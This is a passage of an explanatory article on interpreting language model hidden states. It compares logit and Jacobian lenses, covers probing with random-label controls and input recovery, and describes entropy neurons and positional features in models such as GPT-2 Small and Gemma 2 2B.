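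The code repository *JLence* covers Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and two larger models. Its main prompt calls for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, so "France" is the unstated intermediate step and "Paris" is the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Jacobian lens ranked "France" at or near the top at layer 6 and "Paris" in the top five by layers 7 to 13. The logit lens didn't show "Paris" clearly until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-2B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" around 89th at layers 7 and 8, while the logit lens ranked it in the thousands or worse until about layer 18.

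Only "France" is evidence of an unspoken word here, because "Paris" is the next token. Texts often mention Paris and the Eiffel Tower together, so the early appearance of "Paris" may reflect a direct association with the tower rather than an answer the model reached through "France".

The repository also compares how often each lens's top token matches the model's final prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did at least as well as the Jacobian lens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens did better, matching 11% of the time against 3% at layer 19. This comparison doesn't test for unspoken words, so it isn't a reason to prefer the logit lens for finding them in small models.

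Other results in the repository are harder to interpret. When asked a question about itself, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "Good" while the lens returned "Busy". Nobody knows what the lens should have returned, so the mismatch can't show whether the lens is correct. The repository labels such results anecdotal. Interventions on the word directions had broad effects in the models tested, which had up to 9 billion parameters, whereas the effects in Claude were more selective.

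*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's website, gives a cleaner example, applying both lenses to the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens returned "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" at later layers. The word isn't in the prompt and would be an odd continuation of it, so it is unlikely to be a candidate for the next token. The logit lens also showed "spider", but only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appeared at layer 29. On this one prompt, the logit lens was enough to find the unspoken word, though the Jacobian lens found it several layers earlier.

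## Do hidden states keep the words of the input?

A hidden state could also hold the token that the model has just read. According to *interpreting GPT*, logit lens readings of GPT-2 after the first layer "almost never look like the input", and nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately converts its input into a very different form. Yet a linear probe on GPT-2 Small's states can identify the current word more often than not, even after the last layer. These findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict.

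### Where does the lens rank the input token?

The top token is a crude summary, so nostalgebraist also plotted the input token's rank in the lens output at each later layer. The input token falls sharply in rank right after the embedding, but in many cases it then stays in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, so the input leaves some trace in the readings.

The strength of the trace depends on context. One passage contained three commas, and although all three are the same token, their ranks changed very differently across the layers. In the text that repeats "when people say plasma", the model preserved the first "plasma" strikingly well. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But he admits that this doesn't easily explain why the tokens "G" and "PT" ranked poorly at the first mention of "GPT" in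 a passage, where the model had no earlier copy to use.

Some of these ranks are weak evidence about the input. A comma is a plausible next token almost anywhere, so it would rank fairly high whether or not the model had just read one. "Plasma" is better evidence because it is a plausible next token in few contexts. The result also doesn't hold for every model, since the input token often ranks first in OPT 125M and BLOOM.

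A commenter on the post suggested testing this more directly by training a linear model, called a probe, to reconstruct the input from each layer's states.

### How to train a probe

Suppose we want to know whether GPT-2 Small's states after some layer identify each word's lexeme, the dictionary word shared by forms such as "walk", "walks" and "walked". We run many sentences through the model and save the state at each word as a row of a matrix $X$ with 768 columns. A second matrix, $Y$, has one column per lexeme, with a 1 for the right lexeme in each row and zeros elsewhere.

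A linear probe is a matrix $W$ that makes $XW$ as close to $Y$ as possible. Ridge regression chooses the $W$ that minimizes

$$\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong scores. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely on accidents of the training examples. The problem has an exact solution:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

For a new state $h$, written as a row vector, the probe computes the scores $hW$, one per lexeme, and predicts the lexeme with the highest score. We then measure its accuracy on held-out examples. The language model doesn't change at any point.

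A nonlinear probe replaces $W$ with a small neural network, usually an MLP. It can detect combinations of entries that no weighted sum can, but it can also compute more of the answer itself.

Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't rule out every shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb from the word's identity, without using any information in the state about its grammatical role. If "walk" also occurs in the test sentences, this probe will do well there too.

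Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word form a random label and applies it to every occurrence of that form. If "walk" gets label 3, it has label 3 in every sentence. The researcher then trains an identical probe on these labels and compares the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

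The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word form has which label. If it does nearly as well on them as on real parts of speech, its success on the real ones may come from memorizing too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity shows that the state encodes the property, while low selectivity means the probe may have exploited something else.

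Selectivity can differ even when accuracy is similar. Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of ELMo, an older language model, was no more accurate for part-of-speech tagging than a random baseline, but had much higher selectivity. They also found that linear probes were more selective than MLPs with similar accuracy.

### Dictionary words and inflections

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the broadest application of this method to this question. It covers 25 models, including GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and texts in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Where the tokenizer split a word, the probes used the state at its last piece. One set of probes predicted the lexeme and another predicted the inflection, meaning a category such as plural, past tense or comparative. The English data has 54,816 words, with 7,848 lexemes and eight inflection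 categories.

These are the results of the linear probes on GPT-2 Small. The random-label columns come from subtracting the published selectivity from the accuracy.

| Depth | Lexeme | Random labels | Selectivity | Inflection | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10.0 | 93.9% | 59.2% | 34.7 |
| 25% | 73.7% | 56.6% | 17.1 | 94.8% | 37.2% | 57.6 |
| 50% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 15.2 | 97.1% | 43.0% | 54.1 |
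| 75% | 61.8% | 48.4% | 13.4 | 95.6% | 39.8% | 55.8 |
| 100% | 53.0% | 40.9% | 12.1 | 90.9% | 36.2% | 54.7 |

Across the English models, lexeme accuracy mostly starts between 80% and 100% and declines with depth, though not always steadily. In Gemma 2 2B, it falls from 94% to 69% halfway through the model, rises to 79%, and ends at 73%. Inflection accuracy stays at about 90% or higher throughout, with selectivity mostly between 40 and 60 points. Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero. They conclude that high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from "surface correlations", and that models retain grammatical features while moving away from the word's identity.

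The accuracies are partial evidence that hidden states keep the words of the input. The state after GPT-2 Small's last layer is needed only to predict the next token, yet a weighted sum of its entries picks the current word's lexeme from thousands of candidates more than half the time.

Li and Subramani found that in the middle of GPT-2 Small, a single direction accounts for over 90% of the variation between states. If this direction is much the same for all words, nearly everything that distinguishes one word from another lies in the small remainder. The probe still correctly identifies 67% of lexemes and 97% of inflections from these states.

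### What does a selectivity near zero mean?

The random-label control was designed for properties such as part of speech, where recognizing the word form is a shortcut. For lexemes, recognizing the word form is most of the task. A probe that can tell from the hidden state that the word is "walked" needs only a memorized label to answer either WALK or a random label such as 3. It will do well on both tasks, so subtracting the control accuracy from the lexeme accuracy removes the information we were looking for.

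The probe can learn to apply a word's random label in new sentences only if the hidden states identify the word form. The random-label accuracy in the table is therefore evidence that the states encode word forms. Halfway through GPT-2 Small, a linear probe gives the right random label for 52% of words in held-out examples.

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe itself can learn, so accuracy on the random labels would depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested that assumption for part-of-speech tags. Accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially for all three of its probing methods when a model with random weights replaced the trained one, so it depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that a lookup table with no trained parameters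 solves the control task as well as possible, by returning the label that each word form had in the training data. But the lookup table needs the word form as its input, whereas a probe has to get it from the hidden state.

For lexemes, then, selectivity measures something narrower, namely how much the states group different forms of one word together. A probe that has learned "walk" and "walks" may get "walked" right if the three states are similar, but this similarity doesn't help with random labels. If that's correct, selectivity should be higher in languages where words have more forms. The tables by Li and Subramani allow a rough check. These are the linear results for Qwen2.5 1.5B at half depth, with the number of forms per lexeme calculated from their dataset statistics:

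| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 73.5% | −0.2 |
| German | 1.32 | 70.7% | 8.2 |
| English | 1.49 | 61.0% | 11.7 |
| French | 1.77 | 69.6% | 12.6 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 86.8% | 0.0 |

The first five languages fit. Chinese is the clearest case, since its data has 11,184 lexemes for 11,237 forms. Nearly every form is its own lexeme, so the real labels are about as arbitrary as the random ones, and selectivity would be near zero even if the states encoded every word perfectly. Turkish doesn't fit, and it isn't clear why. The paper's Turkish figures are also inconsistent, with linear accuracy falling to 0.25 in the text but never below 0.53 in the table. The datasets also differ in size, so the pattern in the other five languages is suggestive at best.

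In English, a selectivity of 10 to 17 points therefore indicates that GPT-2 Small groups the forms of a word to some extent. A more direct test would train the probe on some forms of a word, such as "walk" and "walks", and test it on a form it has not seen, such as "walked".

Selectivity is much higher for inflection partly because of how the control works, too. With eight random labels, each label covers about 1,465 unrelated word forms, and one weighted sum of 768 numbers has to separate all of them from the other 10,000. With thousands of labels, each weighted sum has to pick out only one or two forms. (This assumes that the control uses as many labels as the real task, which the near-perfect match in Chinese suggests.) The table for GPT-2 Small supports this explanation, because the probe does worse with eight random labels than with thousands at every depth. The inflection result still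 shows that the real categories are much easier to separate linearly than random groups of words, but it can't show that the model encodes inflection more strongly than lexemes.

Li and Subramani raise two caveats about their results. Lexeme prediction has far more classes than inflection prediction, and most errors involve rare words, so part of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the task. These caveats are less convincing as an explanation for the decline with depth, since the classes and their frequencies are the same at every layer. But having few examples per word could matter more at later layers. The English data has about seven examples per lexeme on average, and many lexemes must have fewer. As later layers mix in more context, the states for one word become more varied, and the probe may need more examples to find the direction they share. The decline in accuracy would then be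 partly due to too few examples.

The nonlinear probe's results support the view that hidden states keep the input's words. Halfway through GPT-2 Small, it identifies 82% of lexemes, compared with 67% for the linear probe. Li and Subramani attribute some of this gain to memorization, because the nonlinear probe has lower selectivity. But the nonlinear probe's accuracy on random labels is 72%, so it recognizes the word form in new sentences more often than the linear probe does.

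At the last layer, the nonlinear probe's accuracy drops to 7.5%, while the linear probe still gets 53%. The linear probe's result shows that the information is still in the states, so the nonlinear probe must have failed to use it. One possible reason is that the nonlinear probe compresses each state to 64 numbers before computing its scores, which the linear probe doesn't do. Another is that GPT-2's states contain a few very large entries, which can make a network hard to train. A nonlinear probe isn't always more powerful than a linear one, and a low score can result from a problem with the probe.

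In checkpoints from the training of two larger models, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and then tended to fall, while selectivity slowly rose. If the interpretation above is right, training makes a word's exact form harder to read linearly but makes the hidden states for different forms of the same word more alike.

### Words that span several tokens

Li and Subramani report that GPT-2's tokenizer splits 42% of the words in this English data into pieces. The hidden state at a word's last piece can identify the whole word only if attention brings in information from the earlier pieces.

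Qwen2.5's results on languages other than English show this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, linear lexeme accuracy for Russian rises from 32% at the start to 90% a quarter of the way through the layers. It rises from 48% to 87% for German and from 54% to 85% for French. The 7-billion-parameter model starts from almost exactly the same accuracies, as we would expect if the state at the start contains only the last piece of the word. A small model trained only on Russian, whose tokenizer presumably splits Russian words less often, starts at 90% and doesn't show this rise. So the words of the input can become easier to read in the first few layers before they become harder to read.

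Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama2-7B joins the pieces of a word. They ran the model on pairs of controlled inputs and copied intermediate results from one run to the other to see which components mattered. For English words, they traced the process to layer 1. Attention passes on a signal specific to each earlier piece, sometimes through an intermediate position, and the MLP combines the signal with the embedding of the last piece. They also trained a probe on early-layer activations to detect whether the joining had succeeded. Given a random success and a random failure, the probe scores the success higher 94–97% of the time, depending on how much context precedes the word.

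A hidden state may represent a word that has no token of its own. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues describe an "inner lexicon" that models use to look up whole words from their pieces. They consider it soft because several vectors can combine to represent a word and the model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. The state at the last piece of "empowers" could therefore represent the verb, which the logit lens has no token for. A probe can detect the verb if the researcher gives it a class for EMPOWER.

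The individual tokens of a multi-token word seem to become less readable in exchange. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht and colleagues, 2024) examines this effect. According to the summary in *From Tokens to Words*, models "forget" the preceding tokens of a multi-token word or name but retain information about previous tokens when they process a single-token word. Feucht and colleagues used this difference to search for sequences that a model treats as units. One of their lists includes "reticulum", "hydroxyl" and "thank you for your understanding", but most of its entries are fragments of code, formulas and reference numbers. If erasure is a sign of stored vocabulary, then either much of that vocabulary isn't words or erasure also depends on something else, such as how predictable a sequence is.

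### Does a token's state contain its letters?

A model receives " apple" as a number, so its input doesn't show that the word has two p's. Any spelling information in the hidden state must come from the model's training. But a probe could also supply this information itself, by recognizing the token and memorizing its spelling.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, prevented this by training and testing their linear probes on different words, so a probe could not benefit from memorizing the spelling of a training word. They trained the probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, using up to 1,000 Wiktionary words for each count. They tested hidden states at a single token, at the last token of a word, and at the end of a prompt such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models came from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama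 3 families and had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Datta and colleagues report that the states in early and middle layers encode the counts, which a linear probe can recover, but that the models often don't give them in their answers. On 10,000 questions whose answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same answer, typically "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

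Separating the training and test words is a better safeguard here than random labels, because a probe for letter counts should generalize to new words. But two different words can still end in the same token, so a probe on the last token of a word could learn that words ending in "ness" contain at least two s's. Long words also contain more of most letters, so a probe that detected only length would beat chance. A useful baseline would predict the count from the last token and the word's length alone. In the single-token test, no token appeared in both sets, so the probe couldn't rely on shared tokens, but it could still rely on length.

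Datta and colleagues go further and argue that the models compute the right answer and later layers suppress it. They base this claim on interventions as well as probes. Probes alone can't establish it, since a state may contain enough information about a word's spelling for a probe to compute the count even if the model never does.

### Can we recover the whole input?

In principle, we can recover the entire prompt from the final hidden state at its last position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in models with GPT-2's kind of architecture, two different prompts almost certainly lead to different final states at that position.

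The proof starts with two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

All of the model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $g$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. $g$ isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the prompts, for example those that make an attention head at the last position attend only to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial parameters therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent has probability zero of moving the parameters onto the set where $g$ is zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a maximum length, so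 the result holds for all of them at once.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and it doesn't rule out two states being too close for a computer to distinguish. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. No two states coincided at any layer. In the smallest model they list, TinyStories-33M, the closest pair was 0.029 apart after the first layer and 2.8 apart after the last, far above their threshold of one millionth. In GPT-2 Small, the distances typically grew with depth.

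Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice, with an algorithm called SIPIT. It takes the states at every position of one layer and works from left to right. At each position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the matching state, then keeps that token. At worst, this requires trying the whole vocabulary at each position, or about a million candidates for 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, but the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered all of 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. With candidates in random order, the search took over an hour. According to the theorem, it should also be possible to recover a prompt from the last position alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

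In a follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) show which tokens are hard to recover. They also used GPT-2 Small, with last-layer states for 10-token prompts from web text. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model produces the target state, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly in the standard setting and 97.5% with twice as many optimization steps and five times as many candidates. Common function words, which have many close neighbours in the embedding matrix, accounted for most of the failures, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

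These failures come from the search, because the states still distinguish the tokens. When every recovered token was right, the recomputed states matched the targets almost to the limit of the computer's precision. A single wrong token made the accumulated error about ten orders of magnitude larger. In a direct comparison on 100 texts, SIPIT recovered every prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is still present when a probe fails. The declining lexeme accuracy and the "forgetting" of word pieces can therefore only mean that the information has become harder to read. But the theorem also holds for a model with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model learned to retain its input during training. SIPIT also uses the entire language model as its decoder, so it demonstrates recoverability only in the weakest sense.

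### Why the lens misses what a probe finds

The toy model with "cat", "dog" and "the" shows how the two methods can give different results. Suppose the third coordinate of the state is 3 if the model has just read "cat" and −3 if it has just read "dog". All three rows of the unembedding have a zero in that position, so the logit lens can't show which word it was, but a linear probe can tell the two words apart by the sign of the coordinate.

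Every coordinate of GPT-2's hidden state almost certainly has some effect on the logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's output probabilities determine its final hidden state up to a linear transformation. If we take the logarithms of the probabilities and subtract one token's value from all the others, the results are linear in the state. The same reasoning applies to a logit lens reading from a middle layer. The 50,257 logits contain nearly all the information in the normalized state, including whatever identifies the input token, so a linear probe on the logits should do about as well as one on the state.

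We miss the input when we look only at the highest-ranked tokens, which show the few directions in which the state pushes the output hardest. A probe can combine small differences between tokens that rank 5,000th and 20,000th, which no one would notice in a grid of words. Nostalgebraist's observation correctly describes the readings, but it isn't evidence that the model has discarded its input.

The final probabilities may also reveal the input. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues from hidden states to output distributions. It also cites several studies whose trained models could often reconstruct a prompt from such a distribution. This makes sense because the current word strongly affects what comes next. If the model predicts "Lincoln" with near certainty, the current word is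 probably "Abraham".

It remains unclear in what form GPT-2's middle layers keep the word. Nostalgebraist considered whether a state stores "plasma" as a prediction of the kind of word that follows "plasma". He wasn't convinced, partly because the earliest readings should then be naive guesses about the next word, but they are often nonsense. The commenter who proposed the linear model suggested that the input might instead be stored in directions that hardly affect the output. Nostalgebraist doubted this too, because it seems wasteful when 1,600 numbers have to represent 50,000 tokens. Probe accuracy is compatible with both. The commenter also proposed comparing the trained probe's matrix with the embedding matrix, which could help decide between the two explanations. If the second is right, the probe should put most of its weight on directions that barely change the logits.

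## What do hidden states hold that is not a word?

GPT-2 Small does have directions that barely change the logits, and it uses at least some of them to control how confident its predictions are. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found them with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix:

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are 768 perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. If we move the normalized state one unit along column $i$, the 50,257 logits change by a vector of length $\sigma_i$, the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. These singular values are sorted from largest to smallest and drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. Moving the state along any of the last dozen or so directions, about 1.6% of the total, therefore has almost no effect on any token's logit. Stolfo and colleagues call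 these directions an effective null space.

A list of words can't show what these directions encode. It can also miss features that vary along a curve and features that no single token names.

### Confidence

In the toy model with "cat", "dog" and "the", the third coordinate is such a direction, because all three word vectors have a zero there. It still affects the prediction once we add root-mean-square normalization, a simpler relative of layer normalization that Llama and Gemma models use. This divides the state by

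$$\mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2\right)}$$

so a large third coordinate shrinks the other two, and with them the differences between the logits:

| State | Divisor | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 0) | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| (2, 0.5, 3) | 2.10 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| (2, 0.5, 10) | 5.90 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The ranking of the words never changes, so the third coordinate controls only confidence. The logit lens includes the normalization, so it would show the probability of "cat" falling, but none of the words it returns would refer to the coordinate that causes the fall.

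GPT-2 Small has neurons in its last MLP that work this way. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that have large output vectors but change all the logits by similar amounts. Training penalizes large weights, so such a neuron probably does something useful besides making particular words more or less likely. They selected six of these "entropy neurons" and found that their output vectors lie almost entirely in the null space.

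To test how the entropy neurons work, researchers fixed each one at its average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final normalization's divisor free to vary and once with it held constant. If TE is the average change when the divisor can vary and DE is the average change when it is constant, then $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ is the share of the neuron's effect that goes through the divisor. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were about the same. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The results were broadly consistent in six other models, from GPT-2 Medium to LLaMA2 7B.

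The strongest of these neurons, number 2378, makes the model less confident when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model predicted the second copy with much more confidence than the first. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", but the text continued differently.

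The neuron gets its input partly from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Forcing one of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text lowered the neuron's activation considerably, and doing this to three heads brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. This suggests that the stream carries a signal that the text is repeating. Stolfo and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but the signal is a good example of a feature that no word in the vocabulary would name.

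Balogh found that neuron 2123, one of the six, was a good indicator of unsettled predictions, although silencing it barely affected the model. In the repetition experiment, suppressing neuron 2123 slightly increased the entropy, while suppressing neuron 2378 reduced it.

### What the lens returns for a direction it can't read

The unembedding ranks the vocabulary for any vector, including one in the null space. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows such rankings in Gemma 2 2B. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. In layer 25, the model's last, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of the length of their input weights in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. These latents typically promote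 tokens that rarely occurred in training and make no sense as predictions.

Yet removing one of these latents, number 14325, from the hidden states lowered the entropy of Gemma's output much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect largely disappeared when Sun and colleagues froze the normalization, as it had with the neurons in GPT-2 Small. A meaningless list of tokens is therefore poor evidence that a direction carries no information. Not every latent in this group affects confidence, though, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others carry different internal signals.

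In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by removing it. They replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2's normalizations with a constant, one at a time, and briefly retrained the model as they went. As expected, the entropy neurons became inactive. On web text, GPT-2 Small's loss ended up 0.067 higher than that of a copy retrained for equally long with its normalization intact, or about 7% higher perplexity. GPT-2 can evidently manage without this way of controlling confidence, though its predictions remained slightly worse even after further training.

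In the same study, Baroni and colleagues roughly estimated how much the divisor matters for ordinary components. Direct logit attribution assigns each attention head a share of a token's logit while holding the divisor constant. When they subtracted a head's output from the final state of the original GPT-2 Small and normalized again, the correct token's logit changed by a different amount. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the real effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). Part of this discrepancy does not affect which word ranks first, because changing the divisor stretches or shrinks the differences between all the logits together.

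*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties, so entropy neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. They may also do more than adjust confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), switching them off changed whether models answered from the prompt or from what they had learned in training more often than switching off random sets of neurons did. A change of scale alone barely affects the order of the tokens, so this result suggests that the neurons' small direct effects on the logits sometimes matter too.

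Some confidence signals show up as words, but the words are misleading. When Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that control this by raising or lowering every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, so one of these neurons moves the output towards the overall frequencies by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. Someone who read only that neuron's top tokens would conclude that it predicts rare words.

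### Position in the text

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the first hidden state contains the position by construction. Whether later layers do anything with it is a separate question, which Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied in Meta's OPT models. An OPT neuron's activation is exactly zero when it is off, so they could simply count how often each neuron fires at each position. They then computed the mutual information between firing and position:

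$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $t$, $f$ is its overall firing rate, and $T$ is 2,048, the length of the texts. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0, and one that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69, using natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05, a threshold low enough to include a neuron that fires on 66% of tokens in the first half and 34% in the second.

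Some of the neurons they found depend on position far more strongly than that. In the second layer of OPT 125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text. They do this at the same positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, so the content of the text can't be triggering them. Their intervals are similar but offset from one another, and together the ten neurons cover every position, with none redundant. The output vectors of such neurons don't seem to correspond to any meaningful set of words.

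These regular patterns are the most common type of positional neuron in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models have only coarser patterns, such as neurons that fire up to a certain point in the text. The regular patterns also appear only after long training. In a 125-million-parameter model that Voita and colleagues trained, the version trained for 300,000 batches had them, but those trained for 50,000 and 150,000 did not. Another version received no position vectors but still developed coarse positional neurons, so it must have derived each token's approximate position from the text it could attend to.

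Position can also mean the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track this distance in Gemma 2 2B, using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For each dense latent (one active on more than 10% of tokens), they measured how strongly the hidden state pointed in the latent's direction. They correlated this with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the text. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents that track position within the whole text appeared throughout the model.

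The paragraph latents didn't respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting. Balogh's paragraph neuron in GPT-2 Small might have been detecting the line break token, and this result addresses that worry, although in a different model. But the method counts any latent with a rank correlation above 0.4, which is only moderate. It would miss a latent that switches on and off at regular intervals, like the neurons in OPT 125M, because its activation doesn't rise or fall steadily with distance.

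### Features that lie on a curve

A feature like position takes many values, and a model may spread them along a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state store a position as a point on a circle:

$$(x, y) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

where $\theta$ grows from 0 to $2\pi$ over the length of the text. The state determines the position exactly. But a linear probe that tries to predict $\theta$ as a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can explain only 61% of its variance, because any weighted sum must return to its starting value after a full turn.

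A different linear probe would pick the right position every time. It gives each position its own class and scores the position with angle $\theta_0$ as $x\cos\theta_0 + y\sin\theta_0$, which is highest when $\theta = \theta_0$. Both probes are linear and use the same two numbers, but the model would seem to represent position poorly if judged by the other probe alone. Researchers who find a low score for a count or a position should therefore check whether the form of the probe caused it.

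The unembedding works like the second probe, with one score per token. It could show a count stored on a curve if the vector for "forty" pointed towards the part of the curve that stands for 40, the vector for "fifty" towards the part for 50, and so on. The vectors need not line up this way while the model is only using the count internally. If they don't, each token's logit rises and falls a little as the state moves along the curve, and the top tokens may have nothing to do with numbers.

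A model can use a count of the current line's length without showing it as a number. Voita and colleagues mention that neurons for line length were already known in 2015 from recurrent networks, an older type of language model. As described earlier, the Jacobian lens returned almost no numbers when Claude only had to continue a passage with lines of the same width.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an intervention on these passages that replaced the lens directions for numbers in the forties with the corresponding directions for numbers in the sixties. When the model was asked for the length of a line, its answer changed from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, its answer changed from F to S. But when the model only had to continue the passage, the intervention did not change where it broke its lines.

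The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number directions were nearly absent in that condition, so exchanging them could change little. Still, the model needs some information about length to keep its lines even, and that information doesn't depend on the directions for number words. The experiment doesn't show what form the information takes. The model might keep a running count on a curve, or compare its position with the previous lines in some other way.

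### Grammar and spelling

Hidden states also carry grammatical information beyond the inflections that probes recover from GPT-2 Small. Hewitt and Manning (2019), cited in *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), used probes to recover the syntactic structure of whole sentences. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma 2 2B whose activity depends on the part of speech of the current token. The vocabulary contains tokens such as " noun", but moving the hidden state towards one would rarely help a model process an ordinary sentence. In Claude, as described earlier, "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for the part of speech.

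A word's role in the sentence is harder to isolate. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They used cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The median distance was 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle layers and 0.19 in the late layers.

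The states therefore differ even though the token is the same, but the word's position and the words before it also differ, not just its grammatical role. In the first sentence, the model computes the state from only "The cat", so it can at best predict that the cat is the subject. A cleaner test would keep the position fixed and change only the role.

Some features concern the spelling of words without identifying a particular word. Sun and colleagues found latents in layers near the end of Gemma 2 2B that promote or suppress tokens with a particular initial letter. For the R latent, which is active on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens begin with R. A researcher can recognize such a feature by looking for what the listed tokens have in common, but would mistake it for a single word or fragment after seeing only the top one.

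### Word sense

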